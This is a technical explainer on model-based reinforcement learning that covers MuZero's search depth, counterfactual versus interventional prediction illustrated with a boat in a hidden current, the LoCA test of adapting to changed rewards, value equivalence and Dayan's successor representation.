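More search during the test could also lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual budget, possibly because model errors compounded. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator removed those errors but raised the median by only about 2 points. Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, did disastrously even with the real simulator, because it visited states that the trained policy would have avoided and where MuZero's value estimates were badly wrong. A perfect model can't make up for poor value estimates if the search relies on them.

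These results do not seem to depend on MuZero's unusual model, which does not have to predict observations. Hamrick and colleagues also trained versions that had to, and found slightly more accurate models but the same overall pattern.

Some later work has made search faster without settling how deep it should go. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer network to expand whole sections of MuZero's tree in parallel. In two small environments, it needed about as much experience as MuZero to learn, but finished training about 11 times faster in the first and 2.5 times faster in the second. It needed 2 simulations per move instead of 50 in the first, and 4 instead of 25 in the second. Each of these simulations adds several layers of the tree at once, so the lower counts are not evidence that less search is enough. The 2020 finding that shallow search often suffices therefore still rests on its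 original evidence, from agents tested mostly on the tasks they had trained on.

### How long interactive video models stay consistent

Interactive video models run much longer rollouts than these planners do. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, according to PC Gamer, and predicts them one at a time, so one minute takes 1,440 predictions. If errors were independent, a model would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of predicting each frame correctly to have an even chance of completing that minute without an error.

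Google DeepMind (2025) announced Genie 3 in August 2025, describing its worlds as "largely consistent for several minutes", with a visual memory of up to one minute. Google later gave a more cautious figure of around a minute of consistency at a conference for game developers, TechSpot reports. Its successor, Genie 4, released as a research preview in late October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice its predecessor's limit, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. DeepMind acknowledges that details and the permanence of objects can still drift in longer simulations, SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports.

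Two minutes is much longer than Dreamer 4's memory of 9.6 seconds, but neither figure is a planning horizon. A scene is consistent if a tree is still there when the user turns back to it. It could stay consistent while showing a robot lifting a box that would have slipped from its grip in reality. Planning requires the model to predict correctly how the outcomes of different actions differ, and a consistency time does not measure that.

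### When it pays to simulate further

A planner that simulates H steps and then uses a stored value has two sources of error. Simulating further exposes it to more of the model's mistakes but makes it less dependent on the stored value. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument extends to this case. If the stored value may be wrong by up to e, and the reward predictions are perfect, the largest possible error in the score is

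B + (e − B) · [γ(1 − ε_T/2)]ᴴ

where B is their bound for a rollout that never ends. The factor in square brackets is less than 1, so the error moves from e towards B as H grows. In the worst case, then, further simulation helps only if the stored value is less accurate than the model's own estimate from an endless rollout. With γ = 0.99, values of up to 100, and a stored value that may be off by 20, the largest errors are:

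| Steps simulated | Model right 99% of the time per step | Model right 99.9% of the time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 19 |
| 100 | 46 | 13 |
| No end | 50 | 9 |

Deep search suits Go for two reasons. The rules are fixed and each move has a definite result, so a model can learn them almost perfectly. A single stone can also change a position enough to make a stored value estimate wrong. Deep search is less suited to a familiar control task with noisy physics, where the value estimate has been trained over thousands of episodes and is more accurate than the model.

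A change of goal can reverse that balance. If the stored value may now be off by 60 instead of 20, even the model that is right 99 per cent of the time is worth running until it reaches states whose stored values are still correct. A change in the environment is harder to handle. When someone swaps the doors in the maze, the model becomes out of date along with the stored values. Until the agent corrects the model, simulating further ahead doesn't help, because the simulation still uses the old layout.

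## What makes a simulation counterfactual

Every rollout, short or long, predicts what an action leads to. *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* argues that world models must be capable of counterfactual simulation, which it describes as reasoning about "what if" scenarios. That description covers more than strict counterfactuals, which are about past occasions. The difference matters because a model can perfectly predict what an action would lead to now and still be unable to determine what it would have led to yesterday.

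### One boat and three questions

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) introduces the difference with a boat in a hidden current. In a simplified version, the boat travels 10 metres along its heading on each trip, and the current also carries it 3 metres east or west, equally often.

An onlooker might ask what usually happens next. If the skipper heads north on nearly every trip, the boat usually ends up about 10 metres further north. This answer reflects the skipper's habits, so it doesn't help anyone thinking of heading east.

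To choose a heading, the skipper needs an interventional prediction, which gives the result of an action, averaged over the unknown circumstances. If the skipper heads east, the boat will end up either 7 or 13 metres to the east, with an average of 10 metres. Researchers write this prediction as P(s′ | s, do(a)), where "do" means that someone sets the action instead of observing it.

Suppose the boat has headed north and ended up 10 metres north and 3 metres east of where it started. The current must have run east on that trip. In the same current, an eastward heading would have taken the boat 13 metres east. This is an individual counterfactual, because it keeps the hidden circumstances of one trip and changes only the action. The interventional average of 10 metres does not take into account the current inferred from that trip.

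The rollouts that a planner such as TD-MPC2 compares before it acts are interventional, since they concern circumstances the agent has not yet met.

### When logged actions mislead a model

A model can get even interventional predictions wrong if it learns from someone who knew more than the log records. Suppose a skipper who can feel the current wants to reach a buoy. He aims 3 metres west of the buoy when the current runs east and 3 metres east of it when the current runs west, so he always arrives. The log records his aim and his arrival but not the current. A model trained on this log predicts that either aim leads to the buoy. An agent that can't feel the current and aims west will miss by 6 metres half the time.

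The current is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a confounder can mislead a network trained to continue records of expert behaviour. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the records leave out what the expert knew. When the model has to pick a box itself, it can only guess. Because every box opened in the records held a prize, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

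The error comes from treating the model's own choice as evidence. If the expert opens box 1, an observer can infer that the prize is there, but a random choice of box 1 reveals nothing. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which leave the odds for the two boxes unchanged:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

Some agents instead choose whichever action usually accompanied the result they want. That fails here too, because opening either box always came with a prize. The correct calculation requires a model of where the prize might be and what each box would then contain, which can't be obtained from the records of openings and prizes alone.

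Hidden circumstances do not always cause this problem. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a proposal for robot planning, gives conditions under which predictions learned from a log are also correct interventional predictions. The main condition is that whoever chose the logged actions used only information the model also receives, apart from independent randomness. The log must also cover the actions in question, since a log of an autopilot that never turns hard contains no evidence about hard turns.

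Agents that learn from their own play, as DreamerV3 does, usually meet the main condition. Dreamer 4 may not, because it learned from human players and its model remembers only 9.6 seconds. A player might turn towards a cave they saw a minute earlier, and the recordings would then make it look as if turning tends to reveal caves.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

To define a counterfactual precisely, researchers write the outcome as s′ = F(s, a, U), where U stands for all the hidden circumstances that affect it and F is a fixed rule. The calculation then has three steps:

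1. Infer U from what happened.
2. Replace the action and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Apply F to predict the new outcome.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) explains that an interventional prediction uses the original probabilities of U, while a counterfactual uses the probabilities of U given the observed event. In the boat example, only one current fits the observed event. When several values of U fit, the counterfactual is a range of outcomes, each with a probability.

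Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, brought this procedure into reinforcement learning with a method called counterfactually-guided policy search. They tested it on a version of Sokoban that randomly hid about 90 per cent of the tiles in each observation. An ordinary model-based agent had to generate levels to train on, and many of these had no solution. The counterfactual method used a logged attempt of 50 moves to infer which level the agent had faced, then simulated ten other attempts at that level. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on generated levels.

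Buesing and colleagues prove that with a perfect model, both methods estimate the same expected reward for a policy, so the result does not show that policy learning requires counterfactuals. The counterfactual method helped because the model was bad at generating levels and better at reconstructing real ones. MBPO starts its short rollouts at logged states for a similar reason, but in this version of Sokoban the agent never saw the full state and had to infer it. The experiment also favored the counterfactual method, because the researchers supplied the true rules of movement and used the hidden levels to train the network that inferred them.

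### Why more data does not settle the question

The rules of Sokoban were given, so only the level was uncertain. An agent that must learn the rule F from experience has a harder problem, because different rules can fit the same data but give opposite answers to the same counterfactual question.

Suppose each trip gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far the boat travels, and the hidden circumstance U is equally likely to be any number in that range. The score for a northward trip (action a) is Y(a) = U. The score for a southward trip (action a′) depends on what U measures. If U measures how clean the hull is, a clean hull helps equally in both directions, so Y(a′) = U. If U measures how strongly the current favours going north, it hinders a southward trip as much as it helps a northward one, so Y(a′) = 1 − U.

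Each trip has only one heading. In both cases, northward and southward scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so you could not tell the cases apart from a million trips, even if a coin toss chose each heading. But if a northward trip scored 0.9, a southward trip in the same circumstances would have scored 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

| | Clean hull: Y(a′) = U | Current: Y(a′) = 1 − U |
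|---|---|---|
| Average score going south | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average gain from switching north to south | 0 | 0 |
| Southward score, had a trip that scored 0.9 gone south | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that switching lowers the score | 0 | 50% |
| Average regret after going north | 0 | 0.25 |

Regret here is how much better the boat would have done on the best heading for that trip. The data determine only the first two rows of the table. Filling in the last three requires knowing how the hidden circumstance works, or observing both headings under the same circumstances, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

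A more powerful generative model does not remove the ambiguity. The model turns random noise into an outcome, so an engineer might infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the noise can have a different meaning under each action without changing any of the model's ordinary predictions. For example, the engineer could replace the noise U with 1 − U for southward trips, and the model would fit the log just as well.

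The ambiguity disappears when nothing is hidden or random. In the original maze, turning right yesterday would have had the same result as turning right today, as long as nobody has changed the maze. The same is true of a move in chess or Go if the question is only what position it would have produced.

### Using the observed outcome as a correction

*Counterfactual World Models* avoids the ambiguity by making an assumption about physics. It starts with an ordinary model μ(z, a), which predicts the average next state after action a. The state z is a compressed description of a camera image, as in V-JEPA 2-AC. After the agent takes action a and observes the result, the method estimates the result of another action a′ as

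ẑₜ₊₁(a′) = zₜ₊₁ + μ(zₜ, a′) − μ(zₜ, a)

The method adds the predicted difference between the two actions' outcomes to the observed outcome. The boat that headed north ended up at (3, 10), in metres east and north. The model's average predictions are (10, 0) for east and (0, 10) for north, so the estimate for east is (3, 10) + (10, 0) − (0, 10) = (13, 0), which is correct. The method needs no further training and doesn't require estimating the current.

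The correction is exact if the hidden disturbance shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action. Real disturbances rarely do this exactly, but many come close over short periods. For example, a boat's motor and the current push it separately, and each changes the other's effect only by first moving the boat to a place where conditions differ. The paper proves that the squared error, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts this share to about a quarter. It also proves that no other method with the same information has a better worst-case rate.

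The researchers tested the correction in simulators, where they could replay an event with the same disturbance but a different action. Their main tests involved a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a container of liquid, with a hidden disturbance that caused about half of the variation in the outcome. The learned model explained 38–46 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96 per cent with it. A predictor with access to the true simulator, but not the observed outcome, explained only about half. The gain disappeared when the researchers swapped in outcomes from other events, so the correction must have used information about the particular event. For a simulated underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94 per cent took sixteen times as much training data.

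They also tested "hindsight planning", in which the agent looks back at an event that has just occurred and searches for an action that would have reached a goal. The corrected model found such an action in 35–69 per cent of events, compared with 14–23 per cent for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. An agent choosing its next action lacks this advantage because the outcome has not yet occurred.

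The correction helps with later actions only if the disturbance persists. When it did, the correction raised success over three further steps from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When a new disturbance occurred at each step, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4–15 points when the agent replanned from its new position, presumably because it carried the model's own errors forward.

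The method fails when the disturbance changes what the action does. For example, a worn motor that delivers only part of each command affects large commands more than small ones. In the robot-hand test with this type of fault, the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones. The version of the correction that performed best in the main tests did worse here than always guessing the average. Contact causes a similar problem, because a small disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block.

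Ordinary data can reveal some of these failures but can't rule them all out. In the example with Y(a′) = 1 − U, the correction estimates 0.9 when the true answer is 0.1, yet the same log could come from a case where the correction is perfect. To rule out such failures, an engineer needs a simulator, repeated trials under the same disturbance, or knowledge of how the disturbance acts. All the published tests took place in simulation. The method also corrects only one step at a time, so it doesn't yet provide long counterfactual rollouts.

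### Comparing plans in one shared situation

*WhatIf* applies the same idea to choosing between plans. Suppose a robot arm has pushed a red block into a blue one. The proposed system would use the blocks' motion to infer their mass and friction and any random disturbance. It would then simulate other actions in that same situation and work out which objects would touch under each action. This could handle cases where the correction fails, since a harder push might create a contact that a gentle one does not.

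Before acting, the system would sample many possible situations and run every candidate plan in each of them. It would switch to the candidate with the highest average advantage over its current plan, less a penalty for uncertain predictions, but only if the probability of harm is low enough. Yang and colleagues define harm as lowering the total reward by more than a set amount in the same situation. For example, a harder push might score 2 points more than the current plan in 90 of 100 situations and 5 points less in the other ten. Its average advantage is 1.3 points, but a planner that allows at most a 5 per cent chance of harm would reject it.

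After acting, the system would calculate its regret in the situation it inferred. It would attribute a bad result to its choice if another plan would have done better, and to luck otherwise. On a second attempt, it would keep its estimates of mass and friction, which are probably unchanged, but draw new random disturbances.

Yang and colleagues describe how they would test the system but report no results. Their probability of harm also depends on how the model links the outcomes of different actions, which they prove that ordinary data do not determine. They add a consistency check to training, in which the model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. But both rules in the boat example would pass this check. Under the second rule, a score of 0.9 going north implies 0.1 going south, which in turn implies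 0.9 going north. Paired trials in a simulator, which the proposal includes as an option, would provide the missing information.

### What planning needs

An agent that wants the highest expected reward needs only interventional predictions. The average gain from switching actions is

E[Y(a′) − Y(a)] = E[Y(a′)] − E[Y(a)]

and each term on the right concerns only one action. It makes no difference which outcome of a′ would have gone with which outcome of a. This also applies to whole plans, and to limits on risk. A planner that must keep the chance of a collision below 1 per cent can check each plan separately. Adapting to stale cheese or swapped doors requires up-to-date interventional predictions, and the causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt showed an agent needs in a changed environment is interventional too.

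Strict counterfactuals matter when the question concerns a particular case. Suppose two headings each bring the boat safely home on 80 per cent of trips. If both would fail on the same trips, switching headings never causes a failure, but if they would fail on different trips, switching turns a success into a failure 20 per cent of the time. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that only counts safe arrivals, but it might matter to someone who must answer for each lost boat. Assigning credit or blame for one episode also requires a strict counterfactual. An agent can learn a good policy without judging individual episodes by averaging over many, as DreamerV3 does.

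A partial exception arises when a hidden cause affects both the agent's inclinations and its reward. Suppose a casino has two machines and can read its customers so well that the machine a player is about to choose always loses and the other always wins. Players who follow their inclination never win, those who toss a coin win half the time, and those who do the opposite of what they first intended always win. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use the agent's inclination in this way and finds that they outperform standard algorithms that lack counterfactual reasoning. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) explains that the inclination is useful because the agent can use it to infer something about the hidden cause. But if the agent notes its inclination before acting, it can treat the inclination as one more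 observation and learn by experiment what each action then leads to, so its predictions are interventional again.

Much the same is true of circumstances that last. If the current will still be running east on the next trip, the skipper should use what the last trip revealed. That takes a memory, an updated estimate of the current, and then an ordinary interventional prediction. However, *Counterfactuals for the Future* (2022) argues for using counterfactuals in some forward-looking policy choices, such as those concerned with inequality, depending on what one assumes about the hidden noise. The aim in these choices may depend on how particular people would fare under each option, which averages leave out.

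A defender of counterfactual simulation can reply that comparing actions in the same situations is useful even if only expected reward matters, because it makes the comparison less noisy. Suppose the hidden current makes the results of two similar headings vary with a standard deviation of 3 metres each. If a planner draws a separate current for every simulated trip, the difference between one trip on each heading has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. If both headings face the same current and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 18 − 2 × 0.9 × 9 = 1.8. Ten shared currents then give as precise a comparison as a hundred pairs of separate currents. Model errors that affect both headings equally also cancel out.

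This is a good reason to simulate in pairs, but it affects how much computation planning takes more than what the agent has to know. The planner draws possible currents for a future trip, so it doesn't need to infer what happened on a past one. It also doesn't need the right link between the outcomes of the two actions. If it wrongly used Y(a′) = 1 − U for the boat with the dirty hull, pairing would double the variance of the comparison instead of reducing it, but the average would still be correct.

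## Whether model-based agents adapt when rewards change

Suppose an agent has learned where each turn in a maze leads, and the cheese it usually seeks goes stale. It should need only to lower the reward it expects from the cheese, recalculate its route and head for the water instead. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test of whether deep reinforcement-learning agents adapt this way. Within two years, researchers had found that MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer, three of the best-known agents that learn a model, did not adapt as well as they should.

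### The local change adaptation test

LoCA stands for local change adaptation, and its logic comes from experiments that psychologists use to detect planning in animals and people. The environment has two places where the agent can get a reward, T1 and T2. In the first phase, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and training runs start all over the environment. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1. Every training run now starts near T1, in a zone the agent can't leave, so it gets the new reward many times but sees nothing outside the zone. The agent isn't told that the reward has changed. At intervals, the researchers pause its learning, place it elsewhere in the environment and record where it goes.

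Changing only the reward at T1 reverses the best route from almost every square. Van Seijen and colleagues first used a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97, which roughly halves the value of a reward that is 23 steps further away. T1's reward was initially twice T2's and later half of it. In both cases, the destination with the larger reward was better unless it was at least 23 steps further away than the other.

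An agent that learns only from direct experience can't work this out, because in the second phase it never takes the routes whose values need revising. A neural network might lower its estimates for distant states anyway, by generalising from the zone, but nothing would limit the reduction to routes to T1 rather than T2. To succeed, the agent has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about where its actions lead and the reward at T2. A stored record of where each route ends would be enough for this, so the agent doesn't have to simulate every step.

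In the original version of the test, a third phase let the agent explore the whole environment again, and the score measured how much retraining it needed:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test runs that reach T2 in time at the i-th check, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that goes to T2 from the first check onwards scores 0. On the grid, a method that recalculated the value of every state from a one-step model scored 0, even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, scored about 39,500 steps. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes each reward back along the path that led to it, scored about 14,900. The test therefore distinguishes planning from fast learning, which ordinary scores on a single task do not.

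### Three agents that did not adapt

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at almost zero speed. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero had carried some of the new information to other states, but not enough to choose correctly from the start. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

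In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) attribute this result to outdated value targets. MuZero trains its value estimates on targets it logged at each move. During the second phase, it logs new targets only inside the zone, so everywhere else it keeps learning from targets logged when T1 gave a reward of 4. Search could not make up for this because the test runs began 80 to 120 steps from either destination, too far for a search of 50 simulations to reach, so it always had to fall back on an outdated stored value.

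Wan and colleagues reproduced this fault in small agents that stored everything in tables. One agent adapted by using its model to update the values of randomly chosen states. A second agent had the same kind of model but failed to adapt when it updated only the value of its current state.

A third agent failed because its model predicted the state two steps ahead from the first action alone. The prediction therefore depended on the agent's usual second step, which was to head for T1. On the original grid, van Seijen and colleagues found that regret rose from about 1,700 steps with a one-step model to 24,900 with a two-step model and 34,800 with a five-step model. The longer predictions had helped the agents learn a task from scratch, but they made the model depend on an old policy.

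Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, on a simulated two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets. They simplified the scoring by counting an agent as adaptive if its average return came close to the best possible in both phases. Both agents mastered the first phase but failed to adapt in the second.

PlaNet failed because its model predicted rewards incorrectly, even though its planning should have been adequate. Like TD-MPC2, it samples action sequences when it chooses an action, but it has no stored values that could go out of date. It simulated 50 steps ahead, and a target was only about 25 steps away on average.

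If the model is trained on a log of all past experience, its data include T1's old reward of 4 alongside the new reward of 1. An even mix averages 2.5, which is still more than T2's reward of 2, so the agent keeps going to T1. The average falls below 2 only when the new records outnumber the old ones by more than two to one. DreamerV2 with a full log kept choosing the worse target in the third phase, even after much longer training across the whole environment.

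Emptying the log when the reward changed did not help either. DreamerV2 then learned the new reward at T1, but its predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. The network was training only on data from the zone, and each weight update also changed what it had learned about other places. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Wan and colleagues did get one learned model to adapt, on Mountain Car. The model was linear, and each of its inputs covered only a small region of the environment, so learning about T1 left most of its other predictions unchanged. The agent came close to the best possible return even when half of its moves were random. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, the agent again failed to adapt, and with longer training its model forgot T2's reward altogether.

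### Forgetting only what is out of date

The agent needs to discard its old records of T1 and keep the rest. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran et al., 2023) does this by changing how the log deletes data. When an ordinary log is full, it deletes its oldest record, whichever state it came from. The modified log deletes the oldest record from states near the new record's state, if it already has enough records from those states. A network measures how near states are. It learns from random exploration at the start of training to place two states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

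DreamerV2 and PlaNet both adapted with this log. In the arm task, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary log. These agents learn from sequences of steps, and the arm still moved as before, so the researchers kept the old sequences and blanked out only the outdated rewards. In a small grid world, a simpler agent adapted with about 25,600 records, but failed to adapt with the best ordinary log, which held 1.8 million. Agents with large ordinary logs came close to the best return there for a while, when new records of T1 outnumbered the old ones and the logs still held some records of other places. They got worse as those other records disappeared.

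These results show that deep networks can pass the test, but the test gives them a long time to adapt. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, DreamerV2 had the entire second phase of 500,000 steps to practise in imagination before it counted as having failed. An agent that counts as adaptive avoids trial and error outside the zone, but it may still adapt slowly. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also note that they changed only rewards, in environments that were easy to explore, and that tasks with more distant goals might require changes to Dreamer's planning as well.

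*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) made adaptation faster by dividing up the model. The agent groups states by reward and in practice forms one group for T1, one for T2 and one for the rest. In the less resource-intensive of the paper's two designs, the groups share a single network but each has its own reward predictor. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent works out which group it belongs to, clears that group's old records and retrains only that group's predictor. Versions of PlaNet and Dreamer built this way adapted much faster than versions with local forgetting, and needed about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agents.

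Alver and colleagues also ran two harder versions of the test. One adds random noise to every reward. The other also makes the zone around T1 slippery in the second phase, so one move in five slips. Results were similar in both. However, the slippery version is a weak test of whether an agent can learn new transitions. The design that uses less computation freezes its transition predictions in the second phase and still succeeded, because an agent outside the zone should go to T2 whether or not the floor near T1 is slippery. Grouping states by reward also suits an environment with only two rewarding places, and might work less well where many places give similar rewards.

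### A model that is right for only one reward

In the LoCA test, T1 and T2 give different rewards from the beginning, so any agent must tell them apart to do well. If the rewards had been the same, an agent like MuZero might never have learned to distinguish T1 from T2, because its model is trained to predict rewards, values and the agent's policy, but not observations.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define what such a model must get right. Let v be any function that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the Bellman operator turns v into a new function:

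(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

This is the expected reward for one step under π, plus the discounted value that v gives the next state. A model has its own operator, T̃_π, which uses the rewards and next states that the model predicts. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if

T̃_π v = T_π v

for every policy π and function v in those sets. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues therefore propose a looser condition, proper value equivalence, under which the model only has to give each policy in the set its true value in every state. Such a model can be entirely wrong about anything that never affects value, such as the colour of the walls. They prove that if the condition holds for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. They also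 show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards this condition.

The guarantee covers only the rewards for which the condition holds. Suppose the cheese and the water are both worth 3, and a model predicts that both turns lead to the cheese. The model gives every policy its correct value, so it is properly value equivalent. Then the cheese goes stale and its reward drops to 1, which the agent learns perfectly.

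| | True values (left, right) | Values in the model (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and water both worth 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cheese falls to 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

The agent no longer has any reason to turn right under this model, and searching further can't help because no sequence of turns in the model leads to the water. A model that also had to predict what the agent sees, as Dreamer's does, would have had to represent the two rooms separately. MuZero's training allows this kind of mistake but doesn't guarantee it, so experiments are needed to find out how good its models are.

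### MuZero's model away from familiar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) measured that quality in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, with 20 or 30 separately trained agents per game. The researchers took states from the agents' own play and compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the total the game gave.

For the agents' usual play, the errors were close to zero over the first few steps and grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). MuZero had trained its model over those same horizons, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

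The researchers then tested the models on less familiar behaviour. They ranked every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the less likely the sequence, the larger the error in its predicted value. They also used each model to evaluate policies that the same agent had followed at other stages of training. Models were most accurate for the policy of their own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models made large errors about the policies that the agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, since a planner can't discover a better policy if its model doesn't predict a higher value for that policy.

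To find out how much the model contributes to planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's stored values with the results of random play inside the model. When the trained policy guided the search, search with enough simulations outperformed that policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true rules of the game. In Breakout, search never beat the policy alone. Without the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The complete program, which uses the stored values, played substantially better with search than without it, so some of the benefit of MuZero's search may come from those values and not from the model.

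The rewards stayed the same throughout these experiments. But a new reward often requires actions the agent used to avoid, and MuZero's model predicts those actions worst.

### What is known about newer agents

The failures of MuZero and DreamerV2 date from 2020 and 2022, and both agents now have successors. There appear to be no published LoCA results for agents introduced in 2025 or 2026, including Dreamer 4, so it is unknown whether the newest agents would pass. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still uses the older results as evidence that an agent can learn a model and search with it, yet fail to selectively revise its outdated predictions. The paper also cautions that LoCA tests only a narrow, local change in reward.

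Most recent work concerns other kinds of change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures how quickly agents relearn after a surprise, such as lava becoming safe to walk on, but this measure doesn't distinguish planning from fast relearning. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) adds a monitor to DreamerV3 that discards old data when the model's prediction errors rise, but it addresses changes in how the environment behaves, not changes in rewards. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the usefulness of old data depends on how large such a change is and how conditions vary over time. This complicates local forgetting, since deleted data can't help if the old conditions return.

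The closest recent evidence is *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), in which three DreamerV3 agents learned four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all their data. By the end, their policies' scores on the second task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. But their world models still distinguished success from failure on that task about as well as when the agents first learned it.

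Nijjer then froze the models and retrained only the policies, using imagined experience. Dreamer's usual training method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three agents. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its imagined runs restored the skill in all three, with no new experience of the real task. This is a single-author preprint with three runs per condition, and it tests a sequence of tasks rather than a changed reward. If the result holds more widely, an agent with a correct model and plenty of imagined practice may still not learn the right behaviour, because the method that turns practice into a policy can fail.

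Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have a world model. But having a world model does not guarantee that an agent can succeed at different goals. DreamerV2 mastered a task with its model, then could not adjust when one reward changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute this problem to the practice of designing agents to learn a single task from as little experience as possible. While the task stays the same, an agent can treat two equally good rooms as one, forget places it no longer visits or leave old values uncorrected without lowering its score. That score therefore gives little indication of how the agent will behave when the rewards change.

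## Flexible choice from stored long-run predictions

A stored value combines where an agent will go with the reward it will get there, so in the LoCA test a single changed reward left MuZero with outdated values in most of the environment. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing only where the agent will go and combining that with the rewards when the agent has to choose. An agent built this way can respond to a new reward at once, without rollouts.

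### A table of expected visits

Dayan's successor representation is a table M. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to state s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits by the current rewards and adds up the results:

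V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), or V = MR for all states together

*Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, derives this from the definition of value. If T contains the one-step transition probabilities under the current policy, then

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R

where I is the identity matrix, and M is the sum in brackets. A planner works through this sum step by step when it has to choose, whereas M already contains the total.

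The agent can learn M without learning T. After each move from s to a next state x, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α · [ 1(s = s′) + γ · M(x, s′) − M(s, s′) ]

Here α is the learning rate. This is a standard model-free rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore suggests that seemingly model-based choices may come from much the same mechanisms as habits. The rule also works without rewards, as in the first ten days of Tolman and Honzik's maze experiment.

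To compare actions, the agent keeps a separate row for each one. In the maze with passages, with γ = 1, it learns these rows for the start point:

| | Left passage | Right passage | Cheese | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the cheese is worth 4 and the water 2, turning left has a value of 4 and turning right has a value of 2. If the cheese's value falls to 1, the agent changes one number in R, recalculates the values of the turns as 1 and 2, and turns right. The calculation would be no harder if the passages were a hundred steps long.

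### Changes that the table misses

Suppose someone swaps the doors, so that the left passage leads to the water. The agent discovers this after being placed in each passage, and it corrects the rows for the passages. But it updates the rows for the two turns only when it leaves the start. The rows for the turns still predict cheese on the left, so the agent turns left and gets water.

Recovery may take a long time. With α = 0.1, every left turn shifts a tenth of the remaining predicted cheese visits to water. The value of turning left falls from 4 towards 2, but never below the outdated value of 2 for turning right, so an agent that always takes the turn with the higher value would never switch. An agent that tried both turns equally often would need seven tries of each before turning right had the higher value.

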